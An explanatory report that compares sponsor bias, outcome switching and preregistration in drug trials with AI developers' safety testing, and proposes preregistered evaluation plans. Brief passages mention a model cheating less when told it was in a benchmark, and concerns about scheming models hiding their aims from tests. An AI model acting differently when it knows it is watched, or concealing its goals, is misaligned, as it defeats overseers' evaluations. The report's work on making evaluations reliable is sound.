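Heres and colleagues stress that they can't prove any of these choices changed a result, because that would require rerunning the trial without the suspect choice. They also considered most of the problems subtle and saw no intent to mislead. Oostrom's data offer a partial check, because they use the same standard measures of efficacy across trials and don't depend on the abstracts' wording. For antipsychotics alone, the sponsorship effect was 0.09 standard deviations and not statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests that companies' choices about what to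 measure and emphasise may explain much of the sponsorship effect in the 27 abstracts, though the antipsychotic sample is too small to be sure.

Heres and colleagues note that independent trials are often too small to detect real differences. The nine in their collection had between 9 and 113 patients per group.

### A null result that isn't very null

Not every review finds sponsor bias. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* (Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics (live bacteria) or prebiotics (ingredients that feed them). It found no significant link between funding and the trials' overall conclusions. The conclusions were positive in 32 of 40 industry-funded trials (80%) and 7 of 11 trials with other declared funding (64%).

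But 80% is 1.26 times 64%, very close to Cochrane's ratios. With only 11 trials in the second group, the 95% confidence interval on that ratio runs from roughly 0.8 to 2.0. A review of this size would detect a real 16-point gap less than one time in five. The result is therefore compatible both with no sponsor bias and with the amount Cochrane found.

The review also found a gap between the trials' data and their conclusions. Of 37 industry-funded trials that measured weight gain, 2 found a significant benefit, but 14 had a positive conclusion about it. None of the 7 trials with other declared funding had one. Some of the positive conclusions may be fair, since normal growth is reassuring in a baby on a new formula. Even so, the sponsored trials more often presented a lack of difference as good news.

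### The evidence on harms is thinner

Most of this research is about whether a product works, while an AI safety test is about whether a product is dangerous. The nearest medical equivalent is a study of harms, and Cochrane could pool only four papers on those. Based on the confidence interval, sponsored studies could report favourable harms results anywhere from a third less often than other studies to almost three times as often.

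One case suggests that the effect can be very large. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) describes research into whether a class of anaemia drugs, often given to cancer patients, could promote tumour growth. Of 34 laboratory studies by researchers without industry funding, 32 found that the drugs set off cell signals that could promote cancer. None of the ten researchers funded or employed by the manufacturers reported such signals.

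A split that extreme would happen by chance less than one time in a million. The two groups may have used different cells or doses, but researchers choose those too. Fugh-Berman describes the question of which group was right about tumours as still open. Other research established that the drugs increased deaths among cancer patients, and Fugh-Berman writes that publication and reporting biases delayed knowledge of this risk by a decade. Fugh-Berman chose this single example to make a point, so it shows how wide the gap can get, not how wide it usually is.

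### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

AI developers make many of the same choices as drug companies. Too little elicitation can make a model look weak, much as too low a dose can make a drug look weak. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra used attacks designed to beat earlier models, which is somewhat like a trial that gives the competing drug at an unsuitable dose. Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competing manufacturer to propose the dose for its own drug. An AI developer could similarly let an outside group choose the tools and the number of attempts before testing begins.

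Cochrane's finding on trial quality also applies to AI safety tests, because a developer can correctly report sample sizes and confidence intervals for a test that was too easy.

Sponsor bias could be larger in AI developers' tests for dangerous abilities than Cochrane's ratios suggest. Most drug trials have to show that a drug has an effect. Missed doses and noisy measurements tend to hide a real effect, so a company that wants a positive result has a reason to run its trial well. AI developers lack this incentive when they test for dangerous abilities, because weak effort makes the model look safer.

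Drug trials also usually have a control group, which shows what would have happened without the drug. Many AI safety scores have no equivalent, although some tests compare two models, or people working with and without a model's help. Siena and colleagues' data give some reason to worry about the lack of a comparison. Among industry-funded trials, 90 of 92 non-randomised ones (98%) favoured the sponsor, compared with 274 of 317 randomised ones (86%). Most non-randomised trials in the study had no comparison group. Researchers may use that design more often for drugs that already look promising, which could explain part of the gap.

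Readers of drug trials can often consult the protocol, which sets out the doses, patients and measures. Full protocols were available for 92% of the industry-only trials in Siena and colleagues' sample, compared with 72% of the rest. Companies were much less open with raw data, which outsiders could freely use in only one of the 303 trials. OpenAI published much less than a full protocol for Astra's fixed jailbreak test.

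A drug company must also satisfy a regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends three to five controlled trials to support approval of an antidepressant, and it reviews the company's trial reports, including some that never appear in a journal. An AI developer can release a model in the US without a regulator approving its safety results.

Because of these differences, readers can't simply discount an AI developer's results by Cochrane's 1.27 or Oostrom's 49%. Researchers also can't easily repeat Oostrom's study for AI. It relied on companies, governments and universities testing the same molecules over several decades, whereas AI developers replace their models within months and often withhold the test items. But an AI test usually costs far less to repeat than a $35 million trial. If developers gave outsiders the items and access to the same version of the model, researchers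 could measure sponsor bias in AI testing much faster than they did in medicine.

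## What happens when the measure can change after the results are in?

A clinical trial usually measures many things. Before it starts, the researchers name one or two primary outcomes, which will decide whether the treatment worked, and list the rest as secondary outcomes. They record the list in the trial's detailed plan, called the protocol, and usually in a public registry. Outcome switching means reporting a different primary outcome from the one chosen before the results were known. People who study it often also count smaller undeclared changes, such as dropping or adding a secondary outcome. Outsiders can check for switching trial by trial by comparing the plan with the published paper, which they can't do for most of the other choices that can favour a sponsor.

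### Ten measures and no effect

Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial compares it with a placebo on ten independent measures. Researchers usually call a difference significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Each measure then has a 95% chance of showing no significant difference. The chance that all ten show none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one significant result is about 40%. With two measures, it is about 10%, according to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

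Some of these flukes will favour the placebo. The chance of at least one that favours the drug is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, which is still about nine times the 2.5% chance for a single measure chosen in advance. The figure is somewhat lower in real trials because measures tend to overlap. For example, a patient who sleeps better will probably also report a better mood.

Measuring ten things is harmless if readers know about all ten. They can divide the 5% threshold by ten and ignore any result that isn't significant at the 0.5% level, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to just under 5%. But if the paper reports only the one measure that came out well, readers have no reason to make the correction.

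A single named measure can also be defined in several ways. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed*, gives the example of a 24-week trial whose plan lists only "CD4 count", a count of certain immune cells. The researchers could report the count at week 24, the change since the start, how many patients' counts doubled, or how many patients gained at least 50 cells. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, describe a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect, ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. The choice of definition could therefore have decided the result, though the reanalysis didn't show that the original researchers had picked a favourable one.

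### Checking 67 trials against their plans

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, and used the registry entry if they couldn't find one. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, without judging the reason for it.

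Even by that standard, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies. The papers left out 19 of the 97 planned primary outcomes and demoted another 4 to secondary outcomes. They also left out 367 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. The researchers added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

The totals depend partly on how COMPare counted. It treated each time point as a separate outcome, so a single trial that measured depression and anxiety at several unplanned times contributed 21 additions. An undeclared change does not prove bias either, because researchers may drop a measure for an ordinary reason such as spoiled samples. COMPare did not test whether the changes made treatments look better, but other researchers have. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review in which switching favoured significant results in half the trials where this could be assessed.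 Prieto and colleagues cite two studies with higher shares, 19 of 23 discrepancies and 54 of 82. In many trials nobody can tell, because the result for the original outcome was never published.

### How editors and authors answered

COMPare sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and they published 23 of the letters. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that requires researchers to report every planned outcome and explain any change.

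| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 online, 2 of them also in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online only |

Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they lacked the space to report every outcome, and that interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol. Neither reason is strong, because the journal's papers included 63 undeclared new outcomes, and checking a trial took COMPare between one and seven hours. In later replies, which Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues published in full, the editors wrote that they had found no "clinically meaningful discrepancies". This is a better argument, at least for the main results, since the journal's papers correctly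 reported 27 of 28 planned primary outcomes, the best record of the five journals. But the papers left out more than half of the planned secondary outcomes.

*Annals* objected to the whole approach. Its editors wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", and that protocols were a better guide to a trial's plan than registries, which are often out of date. Protocols may be the better guide, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public one from before the trial. When COMPare asked for a protocol that was listed in the paper as available on request, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* corrected the paper's statement, and in April 2016 it began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

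In a companion paper on the researchers' replies, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report that 20 teams answered the published letters. Only 8 clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and only one of the 58 trials received a correction to its outcomes. Some teams misdescribed their own papers. One wrote that it had made clear that physician-diagnosed pneumonia was not a primary outcome, but its paper called it a "co-primary outcome".

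The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, had a more serious objection. It had registered every outcome in its paper before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which drug. COMPare judged papers against the plan from before the trial began, and required researchers to declare any later change. The team has a point, because people who haven't seen the results can't choose the measure that came out best. But readers can't tell that a change came before unblinding unless the paper mentions the change and when it happened.

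Three other teams said that their mistake had been failing to update the registry. Updating it would have made the entry match the paper, making the change harder to find. In *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023) compared versions of the registry entries for 292 trials at German university medical centres from four key points, such as the start and end of the trial, and then compared the latest version with the paper. The primary outcome had changed at some point in 161 trials (55%). In 67 (23%) the change was major, meaning that researchers had added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. In 41 trials the latest registry entry matched the paper, so only the older versions revealed the change. The reviewers often disagreed at first about whether a paper differed from its registry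 entry, so the percentages are approximate. But only 2 of the 161 papers mentioned a change, too few for any plausible recount to show adequate reporting.

### What the regulator's file revealed

COMPare could check only trials that a journal had published. To find unpublished trials, researchers need a list of all trials, which the FDA has for approved drugs. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in support of an application for approval. The protocol must set out in advance how the company will collect and analyse the data. The company must then report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis.

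Turner, Matthews and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had published about the same trials (*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, 2008).

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
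| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) were reported as positive. The FDA had judged 38 of all 74 trials positive (51%), including 37 of the 51 that were published (73%). The unpublished trials therefore account for about half of the gap between 51% and 94%, and the 11 trials reported as positive despite the FDA's judgement account for the other half. Nine of the papers on those 11 trials omitted the result for the planned primary outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result.

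Across all 74 trials, the FDA's data showed that antidepressants beat placebo by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. For the published trials alone, the same data showed an advantage of 0.37, and the journal articles reported 0.41. The published literature therefore also exaggerated the drugs' advantage, by about a third. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to companies not submitting papers and how much to journals rejecting them.

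Researchers could see the gap because the FDA's file did not depend on how the trials turned out. It included failed trials, so they could tell which papers were missing, and it recorded each trial's planned outcome, so they could tell when a paper had highlighted a different one. Statisticians have tests that look for signs of missing results using only published studies, but Turner and colleagues write that none can reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out.

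A complete record of test results helps only the people who can read it. The FDA knew about the failed trials when it approved the drugs, but doctors who relied on journals did not. For eight of the 12 drugs, Turner's team had to get paper copies of the FDA's reviews from colleagues who had obtained them under a freedom of information law. If developers share AI test results only with governments, the public could be in the same position as those doctors. If no outsider has a full list of a developer's tests, readers of its system card can't tell whether the card covers all of them or only the ones that went well.

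Reporting later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) published an update with the same title, examining 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 non-positive ones (47%), compared with 11% of non-positive trials for older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and it disappeared when the analysis included only the doses the FDA had clearly approved.

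The remaining problems all concerned two of the four drugs. The FDA had seven trials of vilazodone, and only the two positive ones appeared in journals. For desvenlafaxine, one negative trial went unpublished, and a single paper pooled two others. That paper handled patients who dropped out with a different method from the one planned, and it reported a significant benefit. Neither trial's result was significant on its own, and the paper did not give the separate results until the fifth page of its results section. With so few drugs, one company's decision can change the percentages a lot, but the fall in selective reporting is large enough to take seriously. New registration rules probably contributed, although lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants could also explain some of the fall.

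### When a change is legitimate

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a measure. Medical knowledge may change during a long trial, and scientific opinion about which outcomes to measure in COVID-19 changed while trials were running. Evans's main consideration is whether the decision to change a measure is independent of the trial's data. That depends on where the new information came from, whether anyone has reviewed interim results, and above all who makes the decision. Sponsors and investigators may be the wrong people to decide even if nobody has analysed the data, because a doctor may have noticed that patients on the new drug seem to be improving.

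CAPRICORN, a trial of the drug carvedilol after heart attacks, is a good example of a defensible change. Its primary outcome was death from any cause. During an analysis that concealed who had received which treatment, the safety board noticed that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the planned trial was too small to give a reliable answer. The steering committee therefore added a second primary outcome that combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart problems. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* quotes the trial's account of this change as a model of clear reporting.

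The committee also split the 5% threshold, assigning 4.5% to the combined outcome and 0.5% to deaths alone. *CAPRICORN*, a commentary on the trial, reports that 11.9% of patients on carvedilol died, compared with 15.3% on placebo. The p-value for deaths was 0.031, which would have passed at 5% but was well above the new 0.5% threshold. The combined outcome missed its threshold too. A committee that had seen the results and wanted the drug to succeed would not have made this change.

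These cases suggest three questions about any changed measure. Did the researchers make the change before anyone involved had seen the results? Did they disclose it? Did they explain it? Making the change before seeing the results prevents researchers from picking the most flattering one, but readers can't check the timing without disclosure. Readers also need the explanation, because people who haven't seen the data can still choose a poor measure.

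A late change can still be useful if researchers disclose it. COMPare added two measures at the end of its own study. One was the share of trials with a public protocol, added because some editors had argued that protocols were more reliable. Its paper identifies both measures as unplanned and gives the reasons for them. Evans suggests that readers treat results of this kind with caution until another study confirms them. OpenAI's decision to drop two prompt-injection tests on which recent models scored near the top also does fairly well on these questions, since the company disclosed and explained it.

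Holding researchers to the original measure can delay recognition of a real benefit. The Physicians' Health Study, a large trial of aspirin, stopped early because aspirin seemed unlikely to reduce deaths overall, but the data suggested that it prevented heart attacks. The FDA declined to approve aspirin for that use because heart attacks weren't the planned primary outcome. The benefit may well have been real. But a regulator that made exceptions for promising results would also accept many that were due to chance.

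Timing is often the hardest of the three to establish. ISCHEMIA, a seven-year heart trial, broadened its primary outcome in January 2018, 11 months before its expected end. Its 2012 protocol allowed an independent panel to make such a change if patients had fewer heart attacks and deaths than expected, much the same reason as in CAPRICORN. But according to *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial*, a critical commentary, the full protocol appeared on the public registry only in February 2018, a month after the change. If the investigators had published it in 2012, their critics could have checked that the provision came before the data.

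## Does fixing the plan in advance work, and could it work for AI safety tests?

To preregister a study, researchers publicly record its questions, measures and analysis before anyone knows the results. This is meant to prevent disputes like the one over ISCHEMIA. Medicine has had a large public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, since 2000, and psychologists and economists later set up their own. All three fields now have some evidence on whether preregistration works.

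### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered before publication, while all 25 later trials were.

| Result on the primary outcome | Before 2000, not registered | 2000 or later, registered |
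|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant difference | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand. The best evidence that registration contributed is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure that wasn't the primary outcome. If they had been free to present that benefit as the main result, about half of the later trials could have been reported as successes, which is close to the earlier rate. Kaplan and Irvin's 17 earlier successes include the Physicians' Health Study of aspirin, which they list as a success on heart attacks, although heart attacks weren't its planned primary outcome.

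But a before-and-after comparison can't show what caused the change, because registration wasn't the only thing that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care was improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that happened at the same time. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal inferences.

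They could rule out a few explanations for the fall. Later trials were no more likely to compare the treatment with an effective rival, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. By a rough sorting, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can often shift more easily than rates of death or heart attack, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. But this change explains little of the fall, because among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and similar events, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

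The timing of registration is another weakness. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it entered the registry before publication, and 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so some researchers may have recorded their primary outcome years into the trial. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but nobody can tell from these trials how much.

### Journals that accept a study before it has results

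Some journals offer a stricter format called a registered report. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal then commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), a guide for neuropsychologists, the researchers can make only minor changes to the plan after that, with the editor's approval. They can still add unplanned analyses at the end.

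*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is hard to believe. Psychologists often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so even if every hypothesis had been true, about one study in five should have failed to support its hypothesis. The 44% is more believable, but the standard papers might not have matched it under the same rules, because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas or to recheck findings they already doubt. Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain the gap, but they don't claim to have proved it.

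Parapsychology, the study of supposed powers such as telepathy, is an unusual test of registered reports because most scientists think it has no real effects to find. *Registered reports* (2019) analysed a journal that adopted the format early. In ordinary papers, 66 of 232 tests (28.4%) were significant, compared with 11 of 131 (8.4%) in registered reports. If such powers don't exist and researchers use the usual threshold, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. The 95% confidence interval for registered reports, 4.0% to 16.8%, includes 5%, while the interval for ordinary papers starts at 21.5%.

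### Vague plans, unreported changes and missing results

Ordinary preregistration is weaker, because usually nobody reviews the plan or guarantees publication. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) studied 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Preregistered studies showed about as many signs of p-hacking as the others, but those that also had a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer. Many registrations had no such plan, or one too vague to limit how researchers analysed the data.

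Researchers also depart from detailed plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, looked at 38 plans behind articles that had earned a "Preregistered" badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. They excluded seven plans that lacked basic details, such as the planned analysis or sample size, and four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan. Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The remaining 24 (89%) had at least one change that the article didn't fully disclose, most often to the analysis or to the rules for excluding participants. Some of these changes may not have biased the results, because Claesen and colleagues counted any clear discrepancy, including typing errors. Still, the badge was a poor guide to whether researchers had followed their plan, much as COMPare found for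 medical journals that endorsed a reporting guideline.

Even a legal duty to report trial results does not guarantee that sponsors will post them. US law requires many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 2,686 of them (63.8%), including 1,722 (40.9%) on time. The FDA could fine sponsors who missed the deadline more than $10,000 a day, but DeVito and colleagues found no sign that it had.

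The FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law still had no results on the registry, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) count 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and only 8 formal notices since 2021.

The FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, think most lapses come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. DeVito and colleagues' data give their view some support. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with only 31.4% reported on time, even though the government has no commercial motive to hide results. But overdue industry trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported, which fits the commissioner's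 view better.

A legal mandate may increase reporting even when it is weakly enforced. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) found registry results for 46% of trials linked to seven universities, compared with 77% in earlier research on trials under legal mandates. The two groups of trials differ in other ways, so the mandates may not account for the whole gap.

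### What a preregistered AI safety evaluation would contain

A useful plan for an AI safety test would have to be much more specific than many of these registrations, but it could still fit on two pages. The developer would record the following before running the test.

| Part of the plan | What the developer would record | What it could otherwise do after seeing results |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and its safeguards, or a rule for choosing it | Test several versions and report the safest |
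| Items | Their number and type, and a fingerprint of the file | Drop the items that went badly |
| Elicitation budget | Tools, attempts, computing power and any extra training | Stop trying once the score is reassuring |
| Grader | Who or what grades, by what rule, with what error rate | Switch to a more lenient grader |
| Runs | How many, and how to combine them | Report the best one |
| Threshold | The result that counts as crossing it | Decide that the score it got is acceptable |
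| Consequence | What it will do if the model crosses the threshold | Explain the result away |
| Reporting | A date for publishing every result, with any changes to the plan | Leave out the bad results |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the test file, which commits the developer to the items without revealing them.

A threshold also needs a rule for handling chance. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 20% on a set of 100 hacking tasks, and the model solves 16. The score is below the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 25%. The developer should decide beforehand whether to compare the threshold with the score or with the upper end of the interval, because here that choice determines whether the result counts as exceeding the threshold.

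*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers also register the failure rate they want to be able to detect. For example, a test needs about 600 prompts to have a 95% chance of catching a model that gives dangerous help once in 200 requests. A developer who registered that rate would see before testing began that 100 prompts were too few.

Gringras (2026) preregistered an AI safety study, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of harness, with 60,112 graded answers in total. Gringras specified in advance that an average difference within 2 percentage points would count as no meaningful effect. Two of the harnesses lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, which is within that margin, while the third lowered it by 7.3 points, which is outside it.

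Gringras realised that some registered items meant to test sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not measure a safety property. An addendum to the registration added a proper sycophancy benchmark and kept the old items as a control. Because the original plan is public, readers can see the mistake and how it was corrected, whereas in a study without a registered plan, the failed items could have been dropped without readers knowing.

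Gringras's results also show why the plan should name the grader. If the study had used a simple keyword check for refusals instead of the AI grader, it would have created, reversed or overstated four of its five exploratory findings. Gringras lists 29 separate choices a researcher could make in such an analysis. Even with only two options for each, there would be more than 500 million possible versions of the study if all the choices could be combined freely.

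Registering a plan does not make a weak test strong, however. A developer could register easy items and a small elicitation budget, follow the plan exactly, and publish a reassuring score. Companies that gave a rival's drug at an unsuitable dose could have registered that dose too. Registration lets readers see the weakness before the result is known, but someone still has to read the plan and object.

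### Many proposals, few trials

The most detailed proposal is *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), which divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The evaluator registers a time-stamped plan after the third phase and explains any departures from it at the end of the sixth. Five of the paper's six worked examples apply the template to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. The examples show that the template fits real evaluations, but they don't show that it makes the results more accurate.

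*Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether an evaluation's developers registered its scope and task-selection rules before building it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried, which would expose a result picked from dozens of attempts.

Preregistration is rare in AI safety evaluation; Gringras calls it "virtually non-existent". A funding pitch on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, reports that *Evaluation Cards* checked 635 benchmarks and found the preregistration entry filled in for 0.0% of them. The pitch is for software that would make such commitments checkable, so its author has a reason to stress the gap, but the figure fits Gringras's description. The UK AI Security Institute is an exception. Carro and colleagues note that it reported using preregistration in 2024, partly to speed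 up its work.

Experience elsewhere suggests that preregistration can also cause stress and lengthen projects. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for making it compulsory in AI research, acknowledges these drawbacks, though researchers who have used preregistration generally recommend it. For an AI developer, the extra work should be small compared with the work of building the tests, since someone has to make most of the choices in the table anyway.

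### Are safety frameworks already a kind of preregistration?

Developers with a safety framework have already fixed part of the plan. OpenAI, for example, defined "Critical" and said how it would respond before it had the results for GPT-6 Astra, so readers could compare its decision about that model with an earlier public commitment.

But OpenAI's framework does not state a score that would settle whether a model is Critical, so OpenAI can choose the items, budget and grader for each model, and decide what the results mean after seeing them. Anthropic had similar freedom when it judged that Mythos 5.2's biology results were still below its threshold. A developer can also rewrite its framework between models.

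*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviews Anthropic's framework and the testing programmes of METR and the UK AI Security Institute. It finds that they do more to check whether results carry over to new conditions than to check whether a test is large enough or whether its prompts resemble real use. A developer would have to settle the test's size and prompts in a detailed plan.

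At present, a developer's framework is closer to a clinical trial's statement of purpose than to its protocol. Keeping the framework general is reasonable, because if a developer had written exact scores into it two years ago, many of the tests would now be too easy to tell models apart. The developer could keep the broad thresholds in the framework and register a short plan for each new model, stating which results would count as reaching those thresholds.

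### Would it stop testers from finding surprises?

Preregistration allows unplanned testing as long as researchers label it. This matters for safety tests because many of the worst problems turn up when a tester follows a hunch, which no plan can list in advance. Gringras's most striking result came from a follow-up experiment that was not part of the original registration and is labeled exploratory in the paper. After the third harness lowered safety scores, Gringras suspected that it was removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The follow-up showed that asking the same questions with or without options could change measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points.

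Unplanned bad and good results should also be treated differently. If a tester stumbles on a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer should act on it, since one working example proves that the danger exists. If a developer searches its results and finds a reassuring pattern it hadn't planned to look for, readers should wait for a second test. Developers can also register open-ended testing without scripting it, by fixing the number of testers, their hours and their access, and promising to report every serious finding.

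### Can a plan keep up with a changing model?

A developer may produce a new version of a model every week during training, so a plan tied to one version would soon be out of date. The developer can instead register a rule for choosing the version. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried their method on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the data, 11 configurations, the exclusion rules and a description of which future models would qualify. They ran the same tests on the six qualifying models that companies released afterwards.

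This also prevents a developer from running a test, looking at the score and only then "preregistering" the plan. That problem is worse in AI than in medicine, because a drug trial can take years, while a developer can run many AI tests in an afternoon. Nobody could have done this with the six later models, because they didn't exist yet. A developer could get much of the same protection by registering its plan before training the version it intends to release, although results from earlier versions would still give it a good idea of what to expect.

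Tests during training need different rules from the final test. Carro and colleagues suggest that developers decide at the start which tests will track progress and which to save for the finished model. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for generating personalised content, followed a similar rule. It used previously examined cases only for diagnosis, limited the number of changes to the system, and kept a record of failed attempts. After the final test set was revealed, it could no longer serve as fresh evidence if the system was tuned on it.

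Such rules matter because testing version after version gives an unsafe model extra chances to pass by luck, as does publishing the best of several runs. A developer that fixes a real fault should test again, but it should use new items and keep the first failure on record.

Testing only the finished model may miss some dangers. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do, and that outsiders should also examine versions from earlier in training. A plan can cover these earlier versions by naming the points in the training schedule when the developer will save and test the model.

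### Does publishing the plan give away the test?

Developers have good reasons to withhold some test items, but they can publish most of the plan without them. Disclosing the number of prompts, the pass mark or the reporting deadline would not teach anyone how to make a weapon.

Sensitive parts of a plan can go into a sealed registration. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to share a plan with a trusted third party or a review board instead of publishing it. But a developer could seal five different plans and later reveal only the one that matches its results. To prevent this, a public registry would have to show that each plan exists and when the developer filed it, while the contents stay sealed.

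Sealing the test items doesn't stop the developer from training on them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes that independent bodies hold the test sets and control access to them.

Behavioural tests are the hardest to describe safely. A detailed public description of a scenario could enter a later model's training data and help it recognise the test, which could change its behaviour. Fable 5.2, for example, cheated far less often when peralice told it that it was in a benchmark. The developer could publish the threshold, the number of runs and a fingerprint of the scenario, and release the full description only when it retires the test.

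## How have developers' own results held up when outsiders checked?

Few AI developers register their safety tests in advance, so the best evidence on whether their results are reliable comes from outsiders who have tested the same models. The scores developers report on public tests of ability have mostly held up. Their claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that it behaves well, have held up less well, although outsiders have checked only a few of them.

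### Public tests with fixed answers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
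| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Of the other seven developers, six reported a higher score than Epoch found, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. If each side were equally likely to get the higher score, six or more out of seven would favour the developers about 6% of the time, so developers' scores may run slightly high, though a one-point difference would hardly change anyone's view of a model. Epoch's test could not have detected a difference that small, because with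 standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a single model's score had to be off by roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant.

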